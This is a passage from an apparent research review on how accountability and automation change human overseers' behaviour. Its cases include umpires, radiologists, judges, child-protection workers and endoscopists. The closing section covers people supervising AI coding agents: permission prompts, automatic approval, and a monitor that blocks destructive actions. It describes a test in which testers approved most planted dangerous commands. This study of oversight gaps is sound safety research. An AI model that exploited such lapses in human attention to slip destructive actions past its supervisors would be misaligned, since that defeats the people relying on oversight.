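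Digitisation also raised the average sale price of minority-owned homes by 5 percent and cut racial disparities in house prices by 45 percent. Raymond attributes most of the fall in disparities to changes in what human investors and owner-occupiers paid once they had to compete with algorithmic buyers. Nobody checked these human buyers' decisions or asked them to explain their choices. They may not have known they were bidding against algorithms, so this is evidence about the effect of a competitor's actions, not the effect of being told that the competitor exists.

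Competition can also give people information. Morningstar, a financial research company, has published analysts' ratings of about 4,000 mutual funds since 1999. In 2015, it developed an algorithm to rate more funds by imitating its analysts' past decisions. *When Machine Comes to Town*, a study of these analysts, attributes part of the benefit to the algorithm's ratings of comparable funds that nobody had covered before.

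Studies of named competitors are a poor substitute for studies of overseers. The clearest response they report is switching to work where the competitor expects to beat the AI, and most overseers can't do that. An umpire who watches a baseline, for example, can't exchange it for a line where she expects to beat the camera.

### Making people answerable in the laboratory

To study how accountability changes behavior, researchers need to know how people behave without it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flight task that measured this. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments never did.

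On six occasions, the aid failed to mention something that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. They thought the aid was about 81 percent reliable when it was really 94 percent reliable, so they did not trust it blindly. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without it (88.7 against 83.7).

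Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then made people accountable for different parts of a similar task. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites this experiment as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. Errors fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who holds an overseer accountable only for her speed gives her no new reason to question the machine.

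*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two undergraduates tried to identify targets in a combat simulation, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

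The results are less encouraging for professionals. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator, their performance did not change significantly, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible for their flying that another instruction adds little. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. But the researchers found this link only when they looked back through the data, and these pilots may simply have been more conscientious.

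Having to explain one's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve it either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. Participants were no more accurate on those trials and reached their judgements in the same way, but they were less confident. Lower confidence could be a problem for an overseer who sees a machine's opinion, because she might give it more weight than her own without any better reason to.

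Wilkins also ran an experiment in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a simple computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and earned different scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accountability, because people who think nobody is collecting data may also conclude that the exercise is pointless.

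### When the audience's opinion is known

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999. According to Wilkins's summary of their review, accountability is most useful when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, but do not know what their audience thinks. They then have to prepare for objections from any direction. If they know the audience's opinion, they can simply adopt it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done.

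In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed either thought about it in a more complex way or changed it to conform.

This distinction helps explain why AI oversight and human oversight of AI can have different effects on the same person. An umpire doesn't know what Hawk-Eye will show until she has made her call, so she can't just agree with it. But a radiologist who reads "abnormal" in the corner of an image knows what a manager or a lawyer will see if they open the file. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a related point in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, which is that company managers may expect the people they report to will value an algorithm's advice. Anticipating what a third party wants can lead to worse decisions.

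A simple calculation shows how blame can produce conformity. Suppose an overseer has seen the machine's answer and thinks it is right with probability r. If she agrees and they are both wrong, she suffers a loss of A. If she disagrees and the machine was right, she suffers a loss of D. Her expected loss is (1 − r) × A if she agrees and r × D if she disagrees, so agreeing is better for her whenever

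r > A / (A + D).

If people blame her equally for both mistakes, the threshold is one half, and she picks the answer she thinks is more likely to be correct. If they blame her three times as much for wrongly contradicting the machine, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and she will approve an answer that she thinks has a 70 percent chance of being wrong. She is still paying attention and may have studied the case closely. More effort would help only if it made her confident enough to risk disagreeing.

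### Radiologists and the patient's file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a record of the AI's answer changes what radiologists do. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw findings that the researchers had made up and presented as an AI program's. Twelve of the 90 findings were wrong.

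The radiologists were told either that the AI's findings would stay in the patient's file or that they would be deleted. In the final session, the findings stayed in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area on images the AI classified as abnormal. The table shows the error rates on images where the AI was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unnecessary follow-ups when the AI said "abnormal" |
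|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7 percent | 51.4 percent |
| AI finding deleted | 26.7 percent | 80.5 percent |
| AI finding kept | 33.0 percent | 86.0 percent |
| AI finding kept, with box | 20.7 percent | 80.5 percent |

Keeping the AI's findings on record raised the rates of both unnecessary follow-ups (p = 0.03) and missed cancers, although the increase in missed cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A radiologist who was only more afraid of missing cancer would have ordered more scans in general and missed fewer cancers. These radiologists moved towards the AI's answer whether or not it indicated cancer, as the blame calculation predicts. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI seems legally safer when its answer is on record.

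Keeping a record of the AI's findings accounts for only a small part of the radiologists' deference. About four fifths of the increase in each kind of error occurred even when they believed the findings would be deleted. Most of the deference must have another cause, such as trust in a program they knew to be fairly accurate.

The study was also very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who suspected its true purpose, leaving five, and the AI wrongly reported an abnormality on eight images. The difference of 5.5 percentage points in unnecessary follow-ups therefore amounts to about two readings out of 40. All six radiologists also co-wrote the paper. They expected the researchers to compare their performance in every session, so even the "deleted" condition involved some accountability. But none of them could be sued over a research image, and a record might have a stronger effect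 in a real hospital.

### How jurors treat a doctor who disagrees

Radiologists who fear the record seem to have good reason. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided with the patient was:

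- just over 56 percent when nobody mentioned AI;
- 50 percent when an AI had missed the bleeding too;
- nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it;
- about 33 percent when the AI had missed it and jurors also heard how often its "normal" findings were wrong.

Although the radiologist made the same mistake each time, she was judged somewhat less harshly when the AI had agreed with her and considerably more harshly when it had disagreed.

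The threshold rule for yes-or-no decisions gives a rough idea of how much this should affect her. Suppose losing a lawsuit does her 100 units of harm, an unnecessary scan does her 5, and her chance of losing equals the share of jurors against her. Without AI, the expected harm to her from a missed bleed is 56, so she should order another scan if she thinks the chance of bleeding is above 5 / (5 + 56), or about 8 percent. The threshold falls to 5 / (5 + 75), or about 6 percent, if the AI has reported bleeding, and rises to 5 / (5 + 50), or about 9 percent, if it has reported nothing.

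These changes are modest, as is the difference between kept and deleted findings. They could be larger in practice if a flagged image in the file also makes a patient more likely to sue. Fear of juries plausibly causes some deference, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

Jurors also care how the radiologist reached her decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment from March 2026 in which 282 people considered a case where the AI had correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75 percent thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's finding.

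A second reading takes a radiologist time, and whether it would protect her in other situations is uncertain. According to AJMC (2026), the result may not apply when the AI has missed the problem too. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides and discuss the case before they vote. Still, people judged the same wrong answer less severely when there was evidence of independent thought behind it. This is a form of process accountability, and it gives a radiologist a reason to think for herself.

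Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". When they defer to it, the patient pays for extra scans and worries about them.

### Judges with a recommendation to point to

People can also become bolder when some of the blame for a decision falls on a machine. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release defendants without money bail if a risk score rated them low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to the scores. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to estimate the effect of adding the recommendation.

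In Albright's model, a judge compares two kinds of criticism. If she sets money bail, the defendant may stay in jail because he can't pay. If she doesn't, he may commit a crime or fail to appear in court, and people will say she was wrong to release him. She sets money bail when

(chance of jail) × (cost to her of jailing him) < (chance of misconduct) × (cost to her of misconduct).

Suppose money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge counts his detention as a loss of 1. If released, he has a 15 percent chance of misbehaving, and she counts the resulting criticism as a loss of 4. Money bail has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and release has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation lets her share the blame with the state legislature, the criticism might be a loss of only 3. Release then has an expected loss of 0.15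 × 3 = 0.45, so she releases him, even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Part of this increase may have come from the scores themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. This suggests that the recommendation did more than tell judges about the risk, which should have changed nothing for those who already used the scores.

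A further check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a score.

The evidence that judges responded to the recommendation is better than the evidence that they did so to avoid blame. Nobody measured how much criticism they expected. They may have taken the law as guidance on how much weight to give a defendant's freedom, or preferred not to give the pretrial officer a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a few words on the phone were enough. Albright wrote in a March 2024 version that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover", but wrote in the abstract published by the Minneapolis Fed that it changed "the cost of certain decisions", which leaves open why the cost changed.

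Judges did not always follow the recommendation. Before the law, about 32 percent of all defendants were spared money bail, while the recommendation covered about 90 percent. Increasing the 32 percent by half would still leave money bail in roughly half of cases. The legislature had also chosen an ambitious cut-off, recommending release for anyone who scored below 14 on a risk scale of 0 to 24. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. With a lower cut-off, the same predictions could have helped judges defend strict decisions instead of lenient ones.

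Whether this kind of deference does harm depends on how good the judge's own decision would have been. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A rule that blames judges for disagreeing with the algorithm might improve decisions in such a court, but it would also discourage the few judges whose overrides are useful.

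### Officials who did not follow the score

Child-protection workers have at least as much reason as judges to fear blame. If they leave a child at home and the child is seriously hurt, their notes will show what they knew. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with about 170 of these workers in a US county. Teams of about six met to decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, they could check an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that each child would later be removed from home. They looked at the score in at least 73 percent of these decisions.

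The workers do not seem to have used the tool mainly to protect themselves, because they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The overall number of investigations stayed the same, but the workers chose better which children to investigate. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, among children whose scores the teams could see. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool made it easier to take in a family's history, which left the workers more time to discuss the new allegation and questions such as who had custody.

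Several features of the trial may have kept the workers from following the score to avoid blame. The score came without a recommendation, so nobody could accuse them of defying one. They decided as a group, had helped to design the tool and knew which information it left out. The agency also had too few investigators to investigate every child with a high score. Grimon and Mills did not vary any of these features, so their results cannot show which one mattered.

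One finding suggests that the scores may have given workers some protection from blame. Without the tool, workers investigated Black children with low scores more often than other children with low scores. With it, the rates were similar, and the researchers found no measurable increase in harm. They think the score made workers deliberate more. A low score might also have made it easier to justify not investigating a family, much as the recommendation in Kentucky made it easier to justify release.

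Supervisors in Northampton County responded more directly to a similar score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that, in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals, access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors may have been avoiding blame or may have learned something useful from the score. Since outcomes improved, there is no need to assume they were avoiding blame.

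### Feeling responsible

Employers often put a person in charge of a machine so that somebody is responsible for it. This doesn't work if the person doesn't feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. An AI blocked up to five of them as unsafe, so people could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

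Afterwards, people who had been left with one action felt less responsible than those left with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. A choice between two actions was apparently enough to make people feel that the decision was theirs.

Accuracy was higher when only one action was left and did not differ significantly among the other groups. So in this experiment, the AI improved decisions only when it took away the choice that made people feel responsible. People could always reject every action, even when only one was left, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

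The participants probably had little experience of flying drones, and the crash had no real consequences for them. The experiment also concerns how responsible people feel, not what they will be held accountable for. An employee with only one available button might feel less responsible and still get all the blame, because her name is on the log. Faas and colleagues warn that such a person can become a scapegoat.

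A sense of responsibility may be one reason why automation bias looks weaker among experts doing their own work, a pattern noted earlier from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Two studies in that survey suggest that expertise alone does not prevent the bias. Their participants were domain experts, such as medical students, doing tasks outside their own work. In one, they labelled medical articles by topic and still showed automation bias. But people doing their own jobs usually have knowledge, motivation and accountability together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

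### Which way accountability pushes

This evidence suggests that accountability pushes people towards the decision that will be easiest to defend. When an overseer does not know the machine's answer, that is usually the decision she thinks is correct, unless one kind of mistake attracts more blame, as wrong "out" calls did in tennis. When she has seen the machine's answer and knows that others will see it, agreeing with it is often easier to defend. Fear of embarrassment can therefore make an umpire watch the ball more closely, but it can also make a radiologist order a scan she thinks is unnecessary.

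An employer who wants independent judgement has to change how it assigns blame. Managers who investigate only the cases in which an overseer contradicted the machine make D large and A small, and so teach their staff to agree. They could instead review a sample of all decisions and treat an error the same way whether or not the overseer agreed with the machine. They could also have the overseer record her own answer before she sees the machine's. According to the same survey, people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and the juror experiment suggests that making her own reading first would also help the radiologist if the case went to court.

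We can learn little about named, accountable overseers from anonymous markets. The traders in Jena had reason to worry about whether they could resell a share, but not about having to defend the purchase. Beliefs may still matter in both settings. A trader's behavior depends on what she expects the machine to do, while an overseer's may depend on what she expects her manager to say when the machine disagrees with her.

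## Whether the changes last

Most experiments in which people expected a machine to check or compete with them lasted a few hours, and in one, traders reacted most clearly in their first forecasts. An employer may use a machine checker for years, long enough for people to get used to it, learn from it or forget how to work without it. Tennis umpires shifted their calls over months, but the data end in 2008. Baseball has the longest record, as its leagues have used machines to monitor umpires for more than two decades and, more recently, to make calls for umpires and overrule them.

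### Umpires under cameras

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. A pitch that passes through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above the plate, is a strike, and one that misses it is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

In the mid-2000s, only some baseball stadiums had QuesTec, a computer system that recorded pitches so the league could assess umpires' calls afterwards. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers whose race or ethnicity differed from their own, mainly where there was little scrutiny. In the working-paper version, these low-scrutiny situations are stadiums without computer monitoring, poorly attended games and pitches that could not end the batter's turn.

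This supports the view that people become more careful when they expect to be checked, even if the check cannot change the call. But umpires travel between stadiums, so any restraint they showed under the cameras apparently did not carry over to other stadiums as a habit.

The result may be fragile. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two later papers that re-examined it with data going back to 1997 and 1989. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the answer can change with the data set, the period and the way researchers classify race.

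Umpires' accuracy has improved for much longer. They got 14.3 percent of ball and strike calls wrong in 2010 and 7.2 percent in 2022, according to figures from Mark Williams, who teaches finance at Boston University (Boston University, 2023). Mills (2017), in *Technological innovations in monitoring and evaluation*, found that improvements coincided with new monitoring technology and later with better training and feedback.

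Williams attributes the improvement entirely to umpires' age. If so, the average may have improved because younger, more accurate umpires replaced older ones, even if nobody changed how they worked. Both explanations could be partly right, because Mills found that younger umpires gained more from training and immediate feedback.

Umpires' accuracy did not slip back once monitoring became routine. This fits the view that people become more careful when monitored, but umpires also learned which calls they had got wrong. That may have helped them more than knowing that somebody would check.

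### The first season of challenges

In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system much like Hawk-Eye review in tennis. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask a camera system to check the call. The system displays the pitch's location publicly, and its decision is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to 24 August, or about four per game. The system overturned 53.6 percent of the challenged calls.

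Lee and colleagues compared these months with eleven earlier seasons, using 4.1 million calls in all. To separate a moved threshold from sharper perception, they fitted a curve that, leaving out their adjustments for other factors, is

probability of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge of the zone the pitch passed, and is negative for pitches outside it. The umpire's own boundary, where the umpire calls a strike half the time, lies α inches outside that edge. The parameter σ measures how blurred the boundary is. If σ is 1 inch, the umpire calls a strike 73 percent of the time on a pitch one inch inside the boundary and 27 percent of the time on a pitch one inch outside it. Closer attention would lower σ, and greater reluctance to call strikes would lower α.

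In 2026, the boundary moved inwards by more than the earlier trend predicted, but σ stayed close to its trend. The effect on two common pitches, the standard fastball and the slower changeup, shows up in calls within three inches of the zone's edge:

| Calls near the edge | 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastballs outside the zone called strikes | 41.9 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Fastballs inside the zone called balls | 15.3 percent | 15.4 percent |
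| Changeups outside the zone called strikes | 40.8 percent | 20.2 percent |
| Changeups inside the zone called balls | 13.3 percent | 18.1 percent |

This is consistent with people changing which mistakes they make, but the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026. The table measures every season against the new zone, so some of the "mistakes" before 2026 were calls near an edge that nobody had yet asked umpires to enforce. Lee and colleagues adjust their boundary estimates for the change in the official zone, but warn that the shift could reflect the new zone, the new review system or both.

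The pattern of challenges suggests that umpires' calls are better explained by learning the new zone than by trying to avoid public corrections. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding team challenged roughly 31 to 65 percent of wrong "ball" calls, while the batting team challenged only about 19 to 30 percent of wrong "strike" calls. Catchers also won 59.4 percent of their challenges, compared with 47.4 percent for batters, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). An umpire who wanted to avoid corrections should therefore have called more strikes, but umpires called fewer. This reasoning assumes that umpires did not mind overturned strikes much more than overturned balls.

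Individual corrections seem to have had only a brief effect. After the system overturned a "ball" call, umpires called more strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game than after it upheld one (p = 0.014). They did not call significantly fewer strikes there after an overturned "strike" call than after an upheld one (p = 0.145). Lee and colleagues detected no effect of either kind of correction by the start of the umpire's next game, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

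Even the reaction within a game may be partly the same artefact as in tennis, because the analysis compares only about eight pitches per edge in each game.

Review also coincided with less favouritism. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for the season's best players, generally faced a smaller strike zone than other batters. That gap narrowed in 2026, possibly because of review. But umpires kept their long-standing habit of calling a larger zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes than when he had two strikes and no balls.

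These findings come from the first five months of the system, when players were also adapting. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026) reports that batters swung at 46.2 percent of pitches, compared with at least 47.2 percent in each of the previous five seasons. Umpires therefore had more pitches to judge, and possibly a different mix.

### Taking the robot away

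Before 2026, baseball had tried a more drastic arrangement in its minor leagues, in which a camera system judged each pitch and sent the call to the umpire's earpiece. The umpire announced the call and could overrule it only if it was obviously wrong. Umpires were overseeing an AI, but they had little reason to judge the pitches themselves. Some umpires later moved to leagues without the system or worked games in which it was off.

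Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, used these changes to measure what happened to the umpires' own skill. With the robot, calls were 6.4 percentage points more accurate than before. When the umpires had to judge pitches themselves again, they were 2.0 points less accurate than before they first used it, a drop roughly equal to the gap between an average umpire and one in the bottom 5 percent.

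Umpires who had used the robot in 2022 recovered slowly:

- in the first game back, they were 3.6 points below their earlier level;
- by the 16th game, about halfway through a season, they were 1.7 points below it;
- after 21 games, they were still 1.0 point below it.

Lack of practice explains only part of this, since announcing a machine's decisions for a season apparently hurt umpires' performance more than not working did. The pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, and in their first month back, minor-league umpires were only 0.8 points worse relative to major-league umpires, who had worked a shortened season. The drop after using the robot was 2.9 points over the first five games behind the plate, or about a month's work.

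Cho suggests that the robot may have weakened umpires' incentive to practise. Umpires who had already worked in the major leagues lost 1.5 points, while the others lost 4.9. This fits Cho's suggestion, because the first group had better prospects of promotion to games without a robot, but their skills may also have been more firmly established.

The loss seems to have grown with use. In 2023, the top minor leagues used the robot only from Tuesday to Thursday, and the umpires' rotation made it largely random which of them worked those games. Their accuracy without the robot was 0.3 points lower after one game with it and 1.2 points lower after two in a row. The estimate after three in a row, a drop of 1.0 point, was not statistically significant.

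One possible weakness of these results is that people in some stadiums plotted the pitches by hand and may have moved doubtful ones to match the umpire's call. Umpires could then seem to get worse when they moved to a stadium with cameras. But when Cho used only hand-plotted locations, the loss was still 1.5 points.

The robot's zone was also wider and shorter than the official one for much of the period. An umpire who had learned that zone would make mistakes under the official one without having lost any skill. Umpires did call too many strikes once they stopped using the robot, which fits this explanation, though Cho thinks the extra strikes came from umpires calling strikes when they were unsure. Their calls at first base, where the strike zone doesn't matter, are better evidence of a real loss of skill. When umpires who had used the robot judged whether runners were safe there, teams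 requested about 0.1 more video reviews per game, a rise of 44 percent, and overturned calls accounted for the whole increase.

Cho also reports that the best umpires declined the most. Those in the top quarter the year before fell by 4.7 points, while those in the bottom quarter fell by a statistically insignificant 0.9. Some of that difference may be chance, because umpires who had an unusually good year tend to do worse the next year, with or without a robot.

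Of the long records, this record most strongly supports the view that people make less effort and defer. But these umpires had no independent call to make, unlike an overseer whose decisions a machine checks afterwards. Under the 2026 challenge system, umpires still judged every pitch, and their boundary between balls and strikes did not become more blurred.

A loss of skill also doesn't mean that the machine did more harm than good. If it worked in nine games out of ten, average accuracy would still be 5.6 points higher than without it (0.9 × 6.4 − 0.1 × 2.0). The loss matters more if the machine is likely to fail when the stakes are highest.

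### Endoscopists without their AI

Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

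The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is uncertain. The study had no comparison centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. For example, the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

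Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors might have forgotten how to search for adenomas or just got used to waiting for a prompt. They might break the habit within days, but regaining lost skill could take months of practice. Cho could follow umpires when they returned to a season without the robot, but the Polish study compares only one period before the AI with one after it. The study suggests that people come to rely on the machine, but its evidence is weaker than the baseball evidence.

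### Football referees and video review

In football, experience seems to affect how referees respond to correction. *The Effects of Real-Time Feedback on Effort and Performance* (Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, 2024) studied professional referees who could correct a decision after receiving feedback. It found some evidence that experienced referees put in less effort, but their initial decisions did not get worse, and corrections improved their final ones. Inexperienced referees put in more effort but made worse initial decisions. Corrections made up for these referees' extra mistakes but left their final decisions no better than before.

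Almog and colleagues cite this as evidence that inexperienced referees use feedback as a safety net. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that these referees tried harder. They may have been anxious or put the effort into the wrong things. The experienced referees fit the effort model better, since they relaxed when someone else could catch their mistakes, and this did no measurable harm.

A correction can also affect how a referee manages the rest of the match. *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (Samuel, Galily and colleagues, 2024) examined 120 cases in which video assistants in Israel's top league intervened over a penalty. Referees showed more yellow cards afterwards. They may have been trying to reassert their authority, but players who are angry about a penalty may also commit more fouls.

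The football evidence therefore partly supports the view that people make less effort, but only for experienced referees. It is also of limited relevance to AI oversight, because people review the video and advise the referee. These comparisons also don't show whether referees' reactions fade as they get used to the system.

### When the machine replaces the judge

Some sports have automated calls that officials used to make. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (Cho and Lee, 2026), the Korea Baseball Organization in 2024 became the first top-level league to automate every ball and strike decision. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye in 2025. Automating a call removes the worry about being overruled on it, but people still have to notice if the system stops working.

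Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, reports that someone mistakenly switched off Hawk-Eye, the electronic line-calling system, for three points of a Centre Court match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal at Wimbledon in July 2025. When Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game, Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed out, and the system made no call. The chair umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

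Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterwards that he had thought the ball was out. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, said he could have called it himself, as he had on the previous two points, but assumed he had not seen it properly. Two other officials should have told him the system was down. Bolton also objected to describing Hawk-Eye as AI, because people have to make sure it is working.

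The incident illustrates an omission error, but one match can't show how often such errors happen, or whether the umpire would have acted sooner if he had still worked with line judges. The club has since removed operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking manually. That prevents the same mistake, but if the cameras fail for another reason, the chair umpire will still have to notice and make the call.

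## People who supervise AI systems

The chair umpire at Wimbledon had to notice that a machine he normally relied on had stopped working. People who supervise AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, face a similar problem many times a day. Most of the evidence about these supervisors comes from software development, where agents write code and run commands on someone's computer.

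An agent typically shows a permission prompt before an action such as deleting files, and the person approves or rejects the action. The person can also interrupt the agent while it works, or turn on automatic approval to stop the prompts. A second model often helps supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return.

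Such a monitor checks only the agent, so the supervisor can count on it to catch dangerous actions without worrying that it will expose her. In the effort model, people put in less effort under these conditions.

### Approving and interrupting

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

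That is plausible, but some of the rise is probably mechanical. Someone who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by rejecting one, so she has less need to interrupt it. People who come back 750 times may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Few of the common reasons for interrupting involved danger. In 32 percent of cases people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

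Other data also suggest that supervisors mostly watch whether the agent is doing what they asked. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users in real coding sessions objected to the agent's response after about 46 percent of prompts, and about as often when they left all the coding to the agent. Yet code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone.

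*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65 percent said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest (p = 0.383).

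Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. People who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported more careless approvals than others did. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the first difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

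### A planted dangerous command

People approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous and a careful check took ten seconds, a supervisor who carefully checked every action would spend almost 28 hours for each dangerous one she found. People reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything, though a plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does.

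To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

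| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor let it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the monitor's would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers rejected 15 percent of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. Like the two checkers in the earlier example who find the same faults hard, the testers did worse on the commands that the monitor missed.

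Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, though testers who got through that many prompts may have been hastier to begin with. They were also working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the monitor the default. But these problems would have to be severe to explain the difference between 13.6 and 89 percent.

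This is good evidence that people make less effort, at least when prompts are frequent and nearly always harmless. It is not evidence that the monitor caused the inattention, because the testers were approving actions by hand.

### Reviewing code beside an AI reviewer

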